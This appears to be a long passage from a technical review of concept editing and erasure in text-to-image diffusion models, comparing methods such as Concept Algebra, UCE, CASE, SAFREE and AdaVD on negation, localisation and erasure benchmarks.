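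UCE, double projections and the embedding arithmetic described earlier all treat concepts as directions in the space of text embeddings, but the derivations above don't show that concepts have that form. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) identifies the score as a representation in which concepts can be proved to be directions. The score is the gradient $\nabla_y \log p(y|x)$ of the log-probability of an image $y$ given a prompt $x$, and the noise prediction estimates it up to scale.

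They treat a prompt as a probability distribution over concepts. "A portrait of a nurse", for example, fixes the profession but leaves the person's sex open. Take two concepts, $Z$ and $W$, such as style and subject. Suppose an image consists of one part that depends only on $Z$, one that depends only on $W$, and a remainder $\xi$ that depends on neither, and that an invertible, differentiable function combines them. Wang and colleagues call this condition causal separability. The probability of an image then splits into factors:

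$$p(y|z,w) = p(y_Z|z)\;p(y_W|w)\;p(\xi)\;|\det J|$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives that relate the image to its parts. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is a sum of gradients:

$$s(y) = s_Z(y) + s_W(y) + s_0(y)$$

Changing the style changes only $s_Z$, so each concept has its own subspace of possible changes to the score. This follows from the rules of probability and does not depend on a particular network.

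No comparable argument exists for the text embedding. The encoder's training does not require the vectors of independent concepts to add, and the denoiser passes those vectors through softmax and other nonlinear functions. Even if the vectors of two concepts did add, the probabilities of the resulting images might not multiply. Wang and colleagues caution that some of their results may not hold for other representations. Embedding arithmetic may still work well without a guarantee, but researchers have to measure how cleanly real embeddings separate concepts.

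Their editing method replaces only the part of the score that lies in the subspace of the chosen concept:

$$s_{edit}(y) = (I - P_Z)\,s[x_{orig}](y) + P_Z\,s[x_{new}](y)$$

The program finds the projection $P_Z$ by running the denoiser on prompts that differ only in that concept, such as "a man" and "a woman", and taking the differences between the predictions. A concept with $L$ possible values needs at most $L-1$ directions, so a concept with two values needs only two prompts. For style, Wang and colleagues used 28 styles and kept the strongest directions.

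Suppose the prompt "a golf ball on grass" gives predictions of 0.40 and 0.20 for two numbers in the latent, "a tennis ball" gives 0.15 and 0.50, and the kind of ball affects only the first number. The edit replaces only that number, so the prediction becomes 0.15 and 0.20 and the grass stays the same. A negative prompt can change both numbers.

The subspace depends on the current latent, so it has to be recomputed at every step. Steering a concept with two values can take five denoiser passes per step, compared with two for ordinary guidance. UCE's $M$ is the same for every prompt, starting noise and step.

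The proof assumes that the model has learned the true distribution of images and that separability holds at every noise level. The method also needs prompts that change one concept without affecting the other. Separability can fail for ordinary concepts such as sex and species. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of an image shows sex independently of species. When Wang and colleagues took the direction for sex from the prompts "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", they could not use it to turn a picture of a nurse into a picture of a man.

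Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, found further limits when they added whole scores. They trained models on simple scenes with one object in a given place, then tried to combine the models to generate scenes with several objects. This worked for several objects when they measured each score against that of an empty scene. It failed, often producing no objects at all, when they used a more usual kind of baseline, scenes with one object in a random place. They also showed that a valid combination can exist and still be hard for a sampler to reach.

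Ten raters compared images for 49 pairings of a subject with an unlikely style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. They preferred Concept Algebra 47.6 per cent of the time, ordinary prompting 16.2 per cent and adding the style's score without a projection 16.4 per cent, and rejected all three in the remaining cases. Concept Algebra's lead over the other two methods suggests that confining the change to a subspace matters, but the study did not include embedding arithmetic.

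Gandikota and colleagues compared Concept Algebra with UCE, an edit that amounts to a change of embedding. They measured how far pictures of people in various professions were from an equal balance of men and women, with 0 for perfect balance. For nurses, the unedited model scored 0.99, Concept Algebra 0.91 and UCE 0.39. For receptionists, the scores were 0.99, 0.90 and 0.38. UCE had an advantage because its procedure generated images, measured the balance and adjusted the edit until the balance was close to the goal. With that kind of feedback, an edit can work well without a theoretical guarantee.

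## What measurements show about the link from words to concepts

The formulas for editing text embeddings rest on the assumption that the encoder turns a concept's name into vectors that control whether the concept appears in the picture. Researchers have tested this assumption by using written instructions, tracing single layers, and examining retrained models.

### Instructions to forget

In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether image models can follow an instruction to disregard something, as language models often can. For each of ten targets, they told the models to "forget anything about" the target and then, in the same prompt, asked for a picture of it. When the target was Vincent van Gogh, the models still produced portraits of him or pictures with his brushwork.

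Such a prompt contradicts itself, so drawing Van Gogh is arguably a fair response. A second version avoids the contradiction by asking SDXL for an image that uses nothing associated with Van Gogh. The pictures still showed the target, but the paper gives only examples, not counts, for this version.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each prompt's CLIP embedding and that of a plain description such as "a photo of Van Gogh". Adding the instruction lowered the similarity by 0.045 on average. A control prompt that only repeated the target's name was about as similar to the description as the prompt with the instruction, so much of the small drop probably comes from the longer wording.

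They then deleted words from the prompts that contained the instruction. Removing the target's name lowered the similarity by 0.241 on average, while removing instruction words such as "forget" raised it by 0.027. The instruction therefore moves the embedding away from the target, but only about a ninth as much as the name moves it closer.

Almost none of this showed up in the images. With eight images per target for each type of prompt, the instruction lowered the average similarity between image and description by 0.0006. The similarity fell for six of the ten targets, which is close to what chance would produce.

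The third measurement was the share of cross-attention that went to the target's tokens, averaged over layers, positions and denoising steps. The instruction reduced it by only 0.004, although the instruction's own words received a noticeable share. This reduction isn't evidence that the model understood the request, because attention weights at each position add up to one and any added words can take a little from the others.

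Ten concepts are a small sample, and a single similarity score per prompt may not reflect changes in the individual token vectors that the denoiser uses. Zhang and colleagues also limit their conclusion to models with CLIP-style text encoders.

### Why a written negation differs from a negative prompt

The prompt "grass with no golf ball" puts "no" and "golf ball" in the same embedding. Cross-attention then mixes the tokens' values using positive weights, so it cannot subtract the value for "ball". The negation works only if the encoder has already changed the vector for "ball", or if the denoiser has learned to leave something out in response to the vector for "no".

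Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) point out in *NegT2IBench* that a negative prompt steers the image without the model having to interpret a negation. The user types "golf ball" without "no", and the sampler applies the minus sign when it combines the two noise predictions. The denoiser only has to respond to the target's name.

Elfatairy and colleagues tested written negation in eleven model configurations, including recent ones whose text encoders are large language or vision-language models. They used matched pairs of prompts, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". An image passes only if it contains the cup, so a model cannot succeed by leaving it out. Detectors scored the images and agreed with the majority verdict of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

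| Model | Text encoder | Passes with one positive statement | Passes with one negated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, encoder replaced | CLIP trained on negation | 35.7% | 44.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 57.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-Image | Vision-language model | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| FLUX.2-dev | Vision-language model | 76.3% | 42.6% |

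Nine of the eleven configurations did worse on the negated statement. The two exceptions were the versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, probably because they follow prompts poorly. A model that often fails to make the cup red when asked will also satisfy "non-red" by accident. For the same reason, the size of the drop does not show which models handle negation better.

The colour results show that negation has some effect on newer models. Across all configurations, 85.0 per cent of images passed when the prompt required a colour and 31.3 per cent when it excluded one. If the models had treated "a non-red cup" exactly like "a red cup", at most 15 per cent could have passed in the second case. Still, the most common failure in the whole benchmark was an image that showed what the prompt had excluded, which accounted for 41.5 per cent of failed statements.

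Replacing the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of CLIP trained to represent negation raised overall accuracy only from 14.5 to 14.9 per cent. The two runs also used different guidance scales, so the comparison is a weak test of the encoder. The result does fit Elfatairy and colleagues' explanation that a better representation of "not red" helps only if the rest of the model can use it.

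A second benchmark, from *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026), supports these findings with human judgements. It compares images generated from prompts with and without a negation. In images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, annotators still saw the excluded thing in 87.3 per cent of the negated cases. The opposite error, in which something appeared only when the prompt excluded it, occurred in 3 of 600 cases.

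The automatic score measures how much more strongly image-recognition models detect the target under the positive prompt than under the negated one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no difference. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, compared with an average of 0.027 for three open models. The score correlates only weakly with human judgements on typical prompts, so it is better evidence for the ranking than for the absolute numbers.

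The kind of negation also mattered. FLUX.2 scored 0.058 when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", but 0.027 when it used words like "no" or "not". An opposite gives the model something to draw, so the model doesn't have to subtract a concept.

### Changing the embedding where the words fail

Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation without Confusion* that negation fails most often when the scene implies the excluded object. The prompt "a bakery without bread" tends to produce bread, whereas models easily generate a room without bread. They attribute this to the text representation, in which "bakery" already includes features of bread.

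Their method edits the embedding. A language model writes one set of prompts that feature the unwanted object and another set that describe the scene without it. Singular value decomposition then finds the main direction in the embeddings of each set. With $P_B$ as the projection onto the unwanted direction and $P_S$ as the projection onto the wanted one, the new embedding is

$$\hat x = (I-P_B)\,P_S\,x + P_S\,(I-P_B)\,x$$

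The first term keeps the part of the prompt that matches the bread-free scene and then removes what remains of the bread. The second reverses these steps, which is meant to restore some of the scene's style.

An automatic score based on questions about each picture rose from 0.460 to 0.595 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.661 to 0.842 for FLUX.1, with both denoisers unchanged. Much of the failure therefore comes from how the encoder represents the original words, since the denoiser can evidently leave out the bread when given a suitable embedding. But the scores vary widely with the wording. Unedited FLUX.1 scored 0.855 on prompts with "nothing" and 0.250 on prompts with "without".

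An internal intervention did nearly as well. On FLUX.1, a method that changes the attention computation scored 0.826 in the same test.

*SpaceVLM* (2025) reports a similar benefit from removing the excluded concept from a CLIP embedding. Accuracy on 107 negated prompts was up to 37 per cent higher than with other methods. The test used GALIP, a GAN (an older type of image generator), and a single vector for the whole prompt. The method has not yet been adapted to diffusion models, which take a separate vector for each token.

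### Causal tracing

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) looked for the layers that carry a concept. It used causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model. This work is why some erasure methods edit the text encoder.

In the clean run, the model draws a picture from the caption "a golf ball on grass". In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the word vectors for "golf ball", and the ball disappears from the picture. The restored run uses the same corrupted input, but the program replaces one layer's activations with those from the clean run. If the golf ball comes back, that layer's activations are enough to restore it. The researchers repeat this for every layer and use the CLIP score between picture and caption to judge whether the concept has returned.

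In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, only the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject ("ball" in this example) passed this test. The result was the same for objects, styles, colours and actions.

In the denoiser, the effect was spread over many of the 70 layers tested, and different layers mattered for different attributes. For instance, the first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object. Many of the important layers were outside the cross-attention layers, which are the ones that closed-form methods edit.

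Basu and colleagues also corrupted the entire text embedding, and restoring the activations of certain denoiser layers still produced an image close to the original. With the right activations in place, the model can therefore generate the concept using almost no information from the text it receives.

Part of the text encoder result may come from the test. The noise enters just before the first layer and spreads to other tokens, so restoring a single token in a later layer may come too late. An editing experiment is better evidence. Basu and colleagues changed one matrix in the first self-attention layer with a closed-form edit (called Diff-Q in later papers), and the targets largely disappeared. The same edit in any of the other eleven layers had almost no effect.

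### Newer architectures

The single location in the text encoder exists only in some models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They concluded that it occurs only in models that rely on a single CLIP encoder.

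LocoGen tests which cross-attention layers control a concept by giving a few neighbouring layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while two receive "a house in the style of a painting". If the style disappears, those two layers control it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two adjacent layers were enough to control style and another two to control objects. In SDXL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and five controlled objects. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt.

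This is compatible with the earlier finding that knowledge is spread across the denoiser, because the two tests measure different things. Causal tracing tests whether one layer's activations can bring a concept back, while LocoGen identifies which layers must receive the concept's name for it to appear. For example, the name "Van Gogh" can enter through a few layers while many others produce the brushstrokes.

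Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended this work to three transformer models with different text encoders. They calculated how strongly each block passes information from the target concept's tokens to the image, then gave the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt to see whether the concept disappeared. The important blocks were close together in SANA, which uses a language model as its encoder, and more scattered in PixArt-α, which uses T5.

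Location also varied by concept within a model. In PixArt-α, changing four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80 per cent of artists, but Van Gogh's required around twelve. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, celebrities and landmarks depended on fewer blocks than animals did. Editing a fixed set of blocks will therefore work better for some concepts than others.

A model's text encoders may not all matter equally. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained classifiers to tell from the text vectors inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 whether the picture was missing a requested object. The classifiers were accurate on vectors from T5, particularly in the middle denoising steps, but on vectors from CLIP they were accurate in almost none of the attention heads. This could help explain why editing only the CLIP encoder has a limited effect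 in FLUX, which also uses T5.

The influence of the text also changes during denoising. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced which earlier features contributed to a given feature inside FLUX.1. The computation depended mainly on the prompt in early denoising steps and increasingly on the half-formed image in later ones. The tracing covered only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks, but the pattern agrees with Ban and colleagues' finding that a negative prompt introduced too late removes nothing.

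*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists erasure methods that look for concepts in individual neurons, whole blocks, particular denoising steps or patterns of activations.

### Adding negative words to a retrained model

In tests by Shin and colleagues, Safe Latent Diffusion added little protection against nudity to models already retrained with Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), and SAFREE sometimes made them less safe. DUO fine-tunes a model on pairs of unsafe and safe images. At DUO's second-strongest setting, the number of safe images out of 95 rose by one with Safe Latent Diffusion and fell by eight with SAFREE.

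For violence, the most strongly retrained model's share of safe images fell from 0.607 to 0.560 when Safe Latent Diffusion was added and to 0.540 when SAFREE was added.

Shin and colleagues' explanation is that retraining had weakened the response to the unwanted words. This fits Safe Latent Diffusion well, because a weaker response leaves that method little to subtract.

This explanation fits SAFREE less directly. After retraining, the directions that SAFREE removes from the prompt's embedding may no longer be the ones that lead to unsafe images. SAFREE might also turn a prompt that the retrained model handles safely into one that the retraining did not cover. That would explain why SAFREE did harm, but Shin and colleagues did not test this possibility.

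Other results support the general explanation. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* reports that SAFREE reduced the nudity rate of an unretrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 95.8 to 47.4 per cent on one set of adversarial prompts, so the unwanted words were evidently useful before retraining. They also remained useful against violence in the most lightly retrained version of DUO. However, the violence prompts came from ordinary users and the nudity prompts were adversarial, so the two tests differ in more than their target.

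Replacing the words with an embedding learned from images of the target restored the benefit but reduced fidelity. At the second-strongest setting for nudity, similarity to the original model's pictures (1 means identical) fell from 0.696 with DUO alone to about 0.56 when either method used the learned embedding. Some of that loss is unavoidable because many of the original pictures were unsafe, but ordinary negative words reduced similarity much less, to 0.677 and 0.652.

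An embedding learned from one version of DUO also worked well on the others, which suggests that all the versions still responded to much the same region of the embedding space.

### Combinations that help

Editing the text encoder has worked much better when paired with edits to the denoiser. The HiRM paper combined its edited encoder with three denoiser edits in FLUX.1: ESD, Concept Ablation (which retrains the denoiser to treat the target as a more general concept) and EraseAnything, which was designed for FLUX. The table compares the results with those for DUO at its second-strongest setting, again using prompts designed to elicit nudity.

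| Edited denoiser | Addition | Nudity rate before | Nudity rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Safe Latent Diffusion, written words | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| DUO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SAFREE, written words | 7.4% | 15.8% |
| DUO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Safe Latent Diffusion, learned embedding | 7.4% | 2.1% |
| DUO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SAFREE, learned embedding | 7.4% | 3.2% |
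| ESD, FLUX.1 | HiRM | 41.1% | 12.6% |
| Concept Ablation, FLUX.1 | HiRM | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| EraseAnything, FLUX.1 | HiRM | 29.5% | 3.2% |

Unedited FLUX.1 had a nudity rate of 88.4 per cent on these prompts, and HiRM alone reduced it to 37.9 per cent. If HiRM had reduced ESD's rate by the same proportion, the combined rate would have been about 18 per cent. It was actually 12.6 per cent, and the combination with EraseAnything fell further below the same kind of estimate. CLIP scores on everyday captions changed by no more than 0.001. Adding HiRM made results worse in only one case, raising Concept Ablation's rate from 3.2 to 4.4 per cent on another set of adversarial prompts.

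One likely reason for the difference is that HiRM changes what the encoder sends to the denoiser and does not depend on how the denoiser responds to a list of unwanted words. This cannot fully explain it, because SAFREE also acts mainly on the text representation. The two papers also used different image models and denoiser edits, and neither tested HiRM on a model retrained with DUO.

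## A controlled comparison of text-derived and activation-derived edits

Published erasure methods usually differ in several ways at once, such as their formula, where they act in the model and the prompts that define the target. Moon and colleagues kept most of these constant in the study that introduced CASE, a closed-form edit of the key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used the same prompts and the same kind of formula to derive one version of the edit from text embeddings and another from cross-attention activations.

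### Recognising a concept in new words

Before editing any weights, Moon and colleagues tested how well each representation identifies a concept. For each target concept, they wrote six short prompts, such as "painting by Van Gogh" and "style of Van Gogh". They also filled the same six templates with nine other concepts from the same category, which gave 54 prompts for comparison.

The text version of the test uses the embeddings of these prompts. For the activation version, the program runs the denoiser on every prompt for ten steps, from ten random latents, and averages each cross-attention layer's output over all positions in the image. Singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in the target's vectors, and the program keeps enough of them to account for 95 per cent of the variation. A linear classifier is trained to separate the target from the other nine concepts using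 only the coordinates along those directions.

Moon and colleagues then tested both classifiers on longer and more varied prompts not used in training. The text classifier recognised the target in 12.0 per cent of them and the activation classifier in 65.8 per cent. The activation classifier had 600 vectors for each target and the text classifier had six, but the activation classifier still recognised the target in 64.3 per cent of prompts when limited to six randomly chosen vectors. Their explanation is that an embedding encodes what the user typed, whereas an activation reflects how the denoiser is using those words in a particular picture.

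The test measures only recall, the share of target prompts that the classifier recognises. A classifier that labelled every prompt positive would score 100 per cent, so we need the false-alarm rate to judge how selective the activation directions are. The text classifier may also have been at a disadvantage, because it learned from nine times as many negative examples as positive ones, all of them short, and may have tended to label any long sentence negative.

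The probe is better evidence about varied phrasing than about indirect descriptions. Moon and colleagues present the result as evidence about prompts that evoke a concept without naming it, but the examples they print from the same collection name the target, like "Pikachu runs up a mountain with the sun setting behind it".

### From activations to a weight edit

CASE builds its edit from the same kind of recordings. In each layer, let the columns of $V_F$ be the main directions in the target's activations and those of $V_R$ the main directions in the activations of the retained concepts. The projections onto the two subspaces are $P_F = V_FV_F^{T}$ and $P_R = V_RV_R^{T}$, and the edit is

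$$E = I - P_F(I - P_R), \qquad W_K \leftarrow E\,W_K, \qquad W_V \leftarrow E\,W_V$$

The factor $I - P_R$ first removes a vector's component in the retained subspace. $P_F$ then extracts the target's part of the remainder, and the edit subtracts that part from the original vector. If $x$ lies in the retained subspace, $(I - P_R)x = 0$, so the edit leaves it unchanged ($Ex = x$).

The target can survive in part if it overlaps with the retained concepts. When the target has a single direction $f$ of length 1, the formula gives

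$$Ef = \|P_R f\|^2\, f$$

For an invented example, let "golf ball" be $f = (1, 0)$ and let the only retained concept, "tennis ball", be $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Tennis ball" does not move, and "golf ball" shrinks to $(0.36, 0)$, about a third of its original length. A concept at $(0, 1)$, which had no golf-ball component and was not on the retained list, moves to $(0.48, 1)$ and gains one.

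The directions come from the output of attention, but the edit changes the matrices that supply its input. This works because the output is a weighted average. If $a_i$ is the attention weight of token $i$ and $v_i$ its value, then

$$\sum_i a_i\,(E v_i) = E\sum_i a_i v_i = E h$$

As long as the weights $a_i$ stay fixed, multiplying $W_V$ by $E$ once has the same effect as filtering the activation $h$ at every position and every step, so the edited model runs as fast as the original. Making the edit takes about a minute on one graphics card, most of it presumably spent recording activations.

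CASE also edits the keys, so the output becomes $E\sum_i a'_i v_i$ with new weights $a'_i$. The filter still applies, but the mixture of words that reaches each position can change. Stable Diffusion 1.5 divides each layer into eight heads with separate attention weights, so the equality is only approximate if $E$ mixes numbers from different heads.

There is less reason to edit the keys than the values. Attention outputs are averages of values, so directions found in the outputs need not have any particular meaning among the keys. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options using its own method on FLUX, with the cartoon dog Snoopy as the concept to erase. Editing only the text values lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.08 to 20.10. Editing the keys as well lowered it only slightly further, to 19.95, but raised FID for pictures of ordinary dogs from 9.25 to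 78.22. The result may not carry over to CASE, which uses a different filter on a different model.

### Changing the source of the directions

The central experiment replaces the activation directions in CASE with directions from text embeddings. Moon and colleagues also varied how they collected the activations.

| Source of the directions | Images showing the target | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 39.2% | 0.613 |
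| Activations, ten steps and ten starting latents (CASE) | 13.9% | 0.606 |
| Activations, one step | 74.1% | 0.655 |
| Activations, one starting latent | 8.8% | 0.531 |

The target appeared nearly three times as often with text directions as with activation directions, while retention was almost the same. Both edits change the same key and value matrices, so editing weights inside the denoiser cannot by itself explain the difference.

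The two versions differ in more than the source of their directions. Text-space directions have 768 numbers and can only be applied on the right of $W_K$ and $W_V$, where the embedding enters. Activation directions can only be applied on the left, and each of the 16 layers has its own set. The text-derived edit, like UCE, is therefore equivalent to a fixed change to the prompt's embedding, but in general no such change can reproduce CASE.

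This makes the experiment more relevant to the choice between conditioning and internals than it first appears, but it also leaves two explanations open. CASE may work better because its directions contain information about the picture, or because they are specific to each layer. The ablation lacks a useful control, which would take directions from each layer's values for the six prompts. Those directions would be specific to the layer but depend only on text.

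The one-step result favours the first explanation. Its directions are also specific to each layer, yet they removed far less than the text directions did. Moon and colleagues conclude that activations from a single step miss a signal that is spread over the denoising process. After one step every latent is still mostly noise, so the target's activations probably resemble those of the retained concepts. In that case, the formula for $Ef$ suggests that the edit cancels itself, which would also explain why retention was so high.

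Better prompts can partly offset the weakness of text directions. With the six templates, the text-derived edit left Pikachu in 46.9 per cent of images. When Moon and colleagues replaced the templates with fuller prompts from the collection they also used for testing, the rate fell to 25.1 per cent with six prompts and 16.3 per cent with 50. Retention also fell, from 0.520 with six fuller prompts to 0.441 with 50. For the activation-derived edit, retention rose from 0.531 to 0.607 over the same range, and removal was strong throughout.

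Lengthening the list of retained concepts made removal less effective. Without any retained prompts, the text-derived edit left Pikachu in 7.9 per cent of images but badly damaged other characters. With 180 retained prompts, Pikachu appeared in 55.9 per cent of images after the text-derived edit and in 22.1 per cent after the activation-derived one. The formula predicts this result if the target overlaps more with its neighbours in text space than in activation space.

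### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

The wider comparison uses *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group. Most earlier papers had tested each target on a handful of short prompts. This benchmark has 16,000 for each of 33 concepts: ten artists, ten characters, ten celebrities and three kinds of unsafe content. For each concept, a language model lists related attributes, such as "war" for violence, then writes about 10,000 prompts that combine up to three of them. Translations of 1,000 of these into five languages add another 5,000, and the last 1,000 are optimised prompts for recovery tests.

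The benchmark covers concept removal, picture quality, agreement with the prompt, damage to closely related concepts, prompts in other languages, recovery of the removed concept, and the amount of computation required. The related concepts are the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to the target. For prompts that name the target along with other things, a vision-language model also checks whether the other things still appear.

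Moon, Lee and colleagues ran seven methods through these tests, and none came first in all of them. UCE had the best average rank, although it came sixth both in removing the target and in the recovery test. RECELER, which trains small modules attached to the cross-attention layers, came first in both of those tests but last in drawing the rest of a prompt that named the target.

The CASE study used ten of the concepts (three artists, three characters, three celebrities and nudity) and compared eight methods. The method most similar to CASE is CURE, which uses the same projection formula but takes its directions from text embeddings. The table gives detection rates for art styles, averaged over the three artists, and for nudity.

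| Method | Style: target | Style: retained | Style: recovery | Style: FID | Nudity: target | Nudity: retained | Nudity: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.655 | 0.636 | 0.555 | 13.20 | 0.377 | 0.609 | 0.731 |
| ESD | 0.103 | 0.408 | 0.062 | 14.29 | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.249 |
| MACE | 0.189 | 0.454 | 0.134 | 13.09 | 0.060 | 0.133 | 0.096 |
| RECELER | 0.033 | 0.287 | 0.025 | 14.59 | 0.149 | 0.327 | 0.207 |
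| SAFREE | 0.172 | 0.438 | 0.126 | 25.75 | 0.057 | 0.491 | 0.192 |
| AdaVD | 0.347 | 0.637 | 0.523 | 14.36 | 0.382 | 0.593 | 0.701 |
| UCE | 0.372 | 0.140 | 0.327 | 13.54 | 0.196 | 0.571 | 0.427 |
| CURE | 0.427 | 0.587 | 0.382 | 14.05 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.592 |
| CASE | 0.207 | 0.601 | 0.174 | 13.56 | 0.016 | 0.402 | 0.027 |

CASE left the target style in about half as many images as CURE did and preserved other painters' styles slightly better, which agrees with the ablation. RECELER, ESD and MACE removed more of the target style but damaged other painters' styles much more.

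CASE removed nudity more thoroughly than any other method, but its retention of 0.402 was well below that of SAFREE, AdaVD, UCE and CURE. Nudity has no list of neighbouring concepts to protect, so $P_R$ is zero and the edit removes everything in the target's subspace. That subspace came from 50 user prompts for unsafe images and may include general features of pictures of people.

UCE removed characters and celebrities more reliably than CASE, leaving characters in 1.1 per cent of images and celebrities in 0.2 per cent, against 7.7 and 10.2 per cent for CASE. It also did better in the recovery tests. CASE scored higher on retention, with 0.598 against 0.482 for characters and 0.607 against 0.474 for celebrities. Text-derived directions alone do not explain UCE's success at removal, because CURE also uses them and left characters in 46.3 per cent of images and celebrities in 48.2 per cent.

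Moon and colleagues also erased up to 100 styles at once and compared the CLIP scores of erased and retained styles. With CASE, the gap between them shrank from 7.1 points for ten styles to 3.3 for 100, mostly because the scores of retained styles fell. At 100 styles, the next best method, MACE, had a gap of 1.5 points, and CURE no longer separated the two groups.

### SAFREE and AdaVD

Acting inside the denoiser does not seem to be enough to make an erasure robust. AdaVD changes cross-attention values during generation, while SAFREE mainly edits the prompt's embedding, yet AdaVD did worse in recovery tests for styles. Recovery prompts produced the target style in 52.3 per cent of images with AdaVD, close to the unedited model's 55.5 per cent, and in 12.6 per cent with SAFREE.

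The celebrity results are more extreme. AdaVD left none of the three people recognisable on ordinary prompts, but recovery prompts brought them back in 41.6 per cent of images, compared with 45.0 per cent for the unedited model. The rate with SAFREE was 0.3 per cent.

SAFREE's robustness came with lower image quality. Its FID for styles was 25.75, against 14.36 for AdaVD, and it preserved other painters' styles much less well. A method that substantially alters many prompts will also disrupt many recovery prompts, so some of SAFREE's robustness may come from altering prompts indiscriminately. The part of SAFREE that acts inside the denoiser may also contribute.

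AdaVD acts on internal vectors but takes its target direction from text, and it subtracts less from tokens that do not resemble the target. An unusual prompt could therefore still produce the concept through values that AdaVD barely changes. If so, AdaVD's weakness fits the finding that text-derived directions miss unfamiliar phrasings.

The nudity results for AdaVD need more caution because they differ between studies. In the CASE study, AdaVD did not reduce nudity on ordinary prompts, with a detection rate of 0.382 against 0.377 for the unedited model. Zhou and colleagues, who include AdaVD's developers, found that it cut nudity detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 406 to 95, while SAFREE cut them to 58. Averaged over several recovery tests, the two methods' rates were nearly equal, at 40.9 per cent for SAFREE and 42.6 per cent for AdaVD. Moon and colleagues ran their own four recovery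 tests for nudity, and SAFREE did better than AdaVD in three but far worse in the fourth.

Zhou and colleagues also improved AdaVD while still editing the same cross-attention values. In CLIP's text encoder, information about a named character such as Snoopy is concentrated near the last word of the name, while information about nudity builds up towards the end of the prompt. Their new version constructs the target direction differently for the two cases and sets a separate threshold for each layer. Nudity detections fell from 95 to 26, and the average recovery rate fell from 42.6 to 27.2 per cent.

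Methods that use activation-derived directions also vary widely in how well they work. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on the prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected. Detections of exposed body parts fell from 612 with the unedited model to 130 with UCE and 113 with one version of ESD. CASteer, which subtracts a direction computed from activations with and without the target, reduced them to 24, while SAeUron, which also works on activations, reduced them to 372.

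Even in activation space, a target shares directions with other concepts. At its default threshold, CASteer's test detected the target in 65 per cent of retained activations and missed it in 21 per cent of target activations. Wu and colleagues reduce this overlap by removing the part of the target's direction that retained concepts share, much as $I - P_R$ does in CASE. When Snoopy was the target, removing all of the shared part left him recognisable, so they remove a smaller fraction where the overlap is large.

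### Detectors, averages and newer models

Moon and colleagues tested their own method on their own group's benchmark, and the results for AdaVD show how much a competitor's score can depend on who runs it. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) argue that differences in data, metrics and settings have made published results hard to compare. Their open-source library, *eval-unlearn*, is meant to address this by running twelve methods through a common set of tests. The twelve include UCE, ESD and SAFREE, but not CASE.

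The detectors add further uncertainty. In the benchmark's validation tests, the vision-language model identified characters correctly in 83.2 per cent of images and styles in 82.5 per cent. For styles, the difference in retention between CASE and CURE (0.601 against 0.587) is small compared with the detectors' error rates, while the gap in removal is much larger.

The nudity detection results differ between the two versions of the paper. In the first version, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026), which called the method PURE, the edit lowered nudity detections from 51.5 to 35.2 per cent. In the later version, it lowered them from 37.7 to 1.6 per cent. Retention and FID are identical in both versions, which suggests that the detection procedure changed but the edit did not. The first version used a classifier for inappropriate images in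 general, so it may have counted images without nudity.

CASE's overall lead also depends on how the goals are weighted. On the later nudity figures, the harmonic mean that Moon and colleagues use is 0.61 for CASE and 0.59 for UCE, even though recovery prompts produced nudity in 2.7 per cent of images with CASE and 42.7 per cent with UCE. For styles, the same formula gives AdaVD 0.55 and SAFREE 0.48, because SAFREE's poor FID outweighs its robustness. A company worried mainly about deliberate misuse would rank these methods differently from one that wants to leave ordinary users' pictures unchanged.

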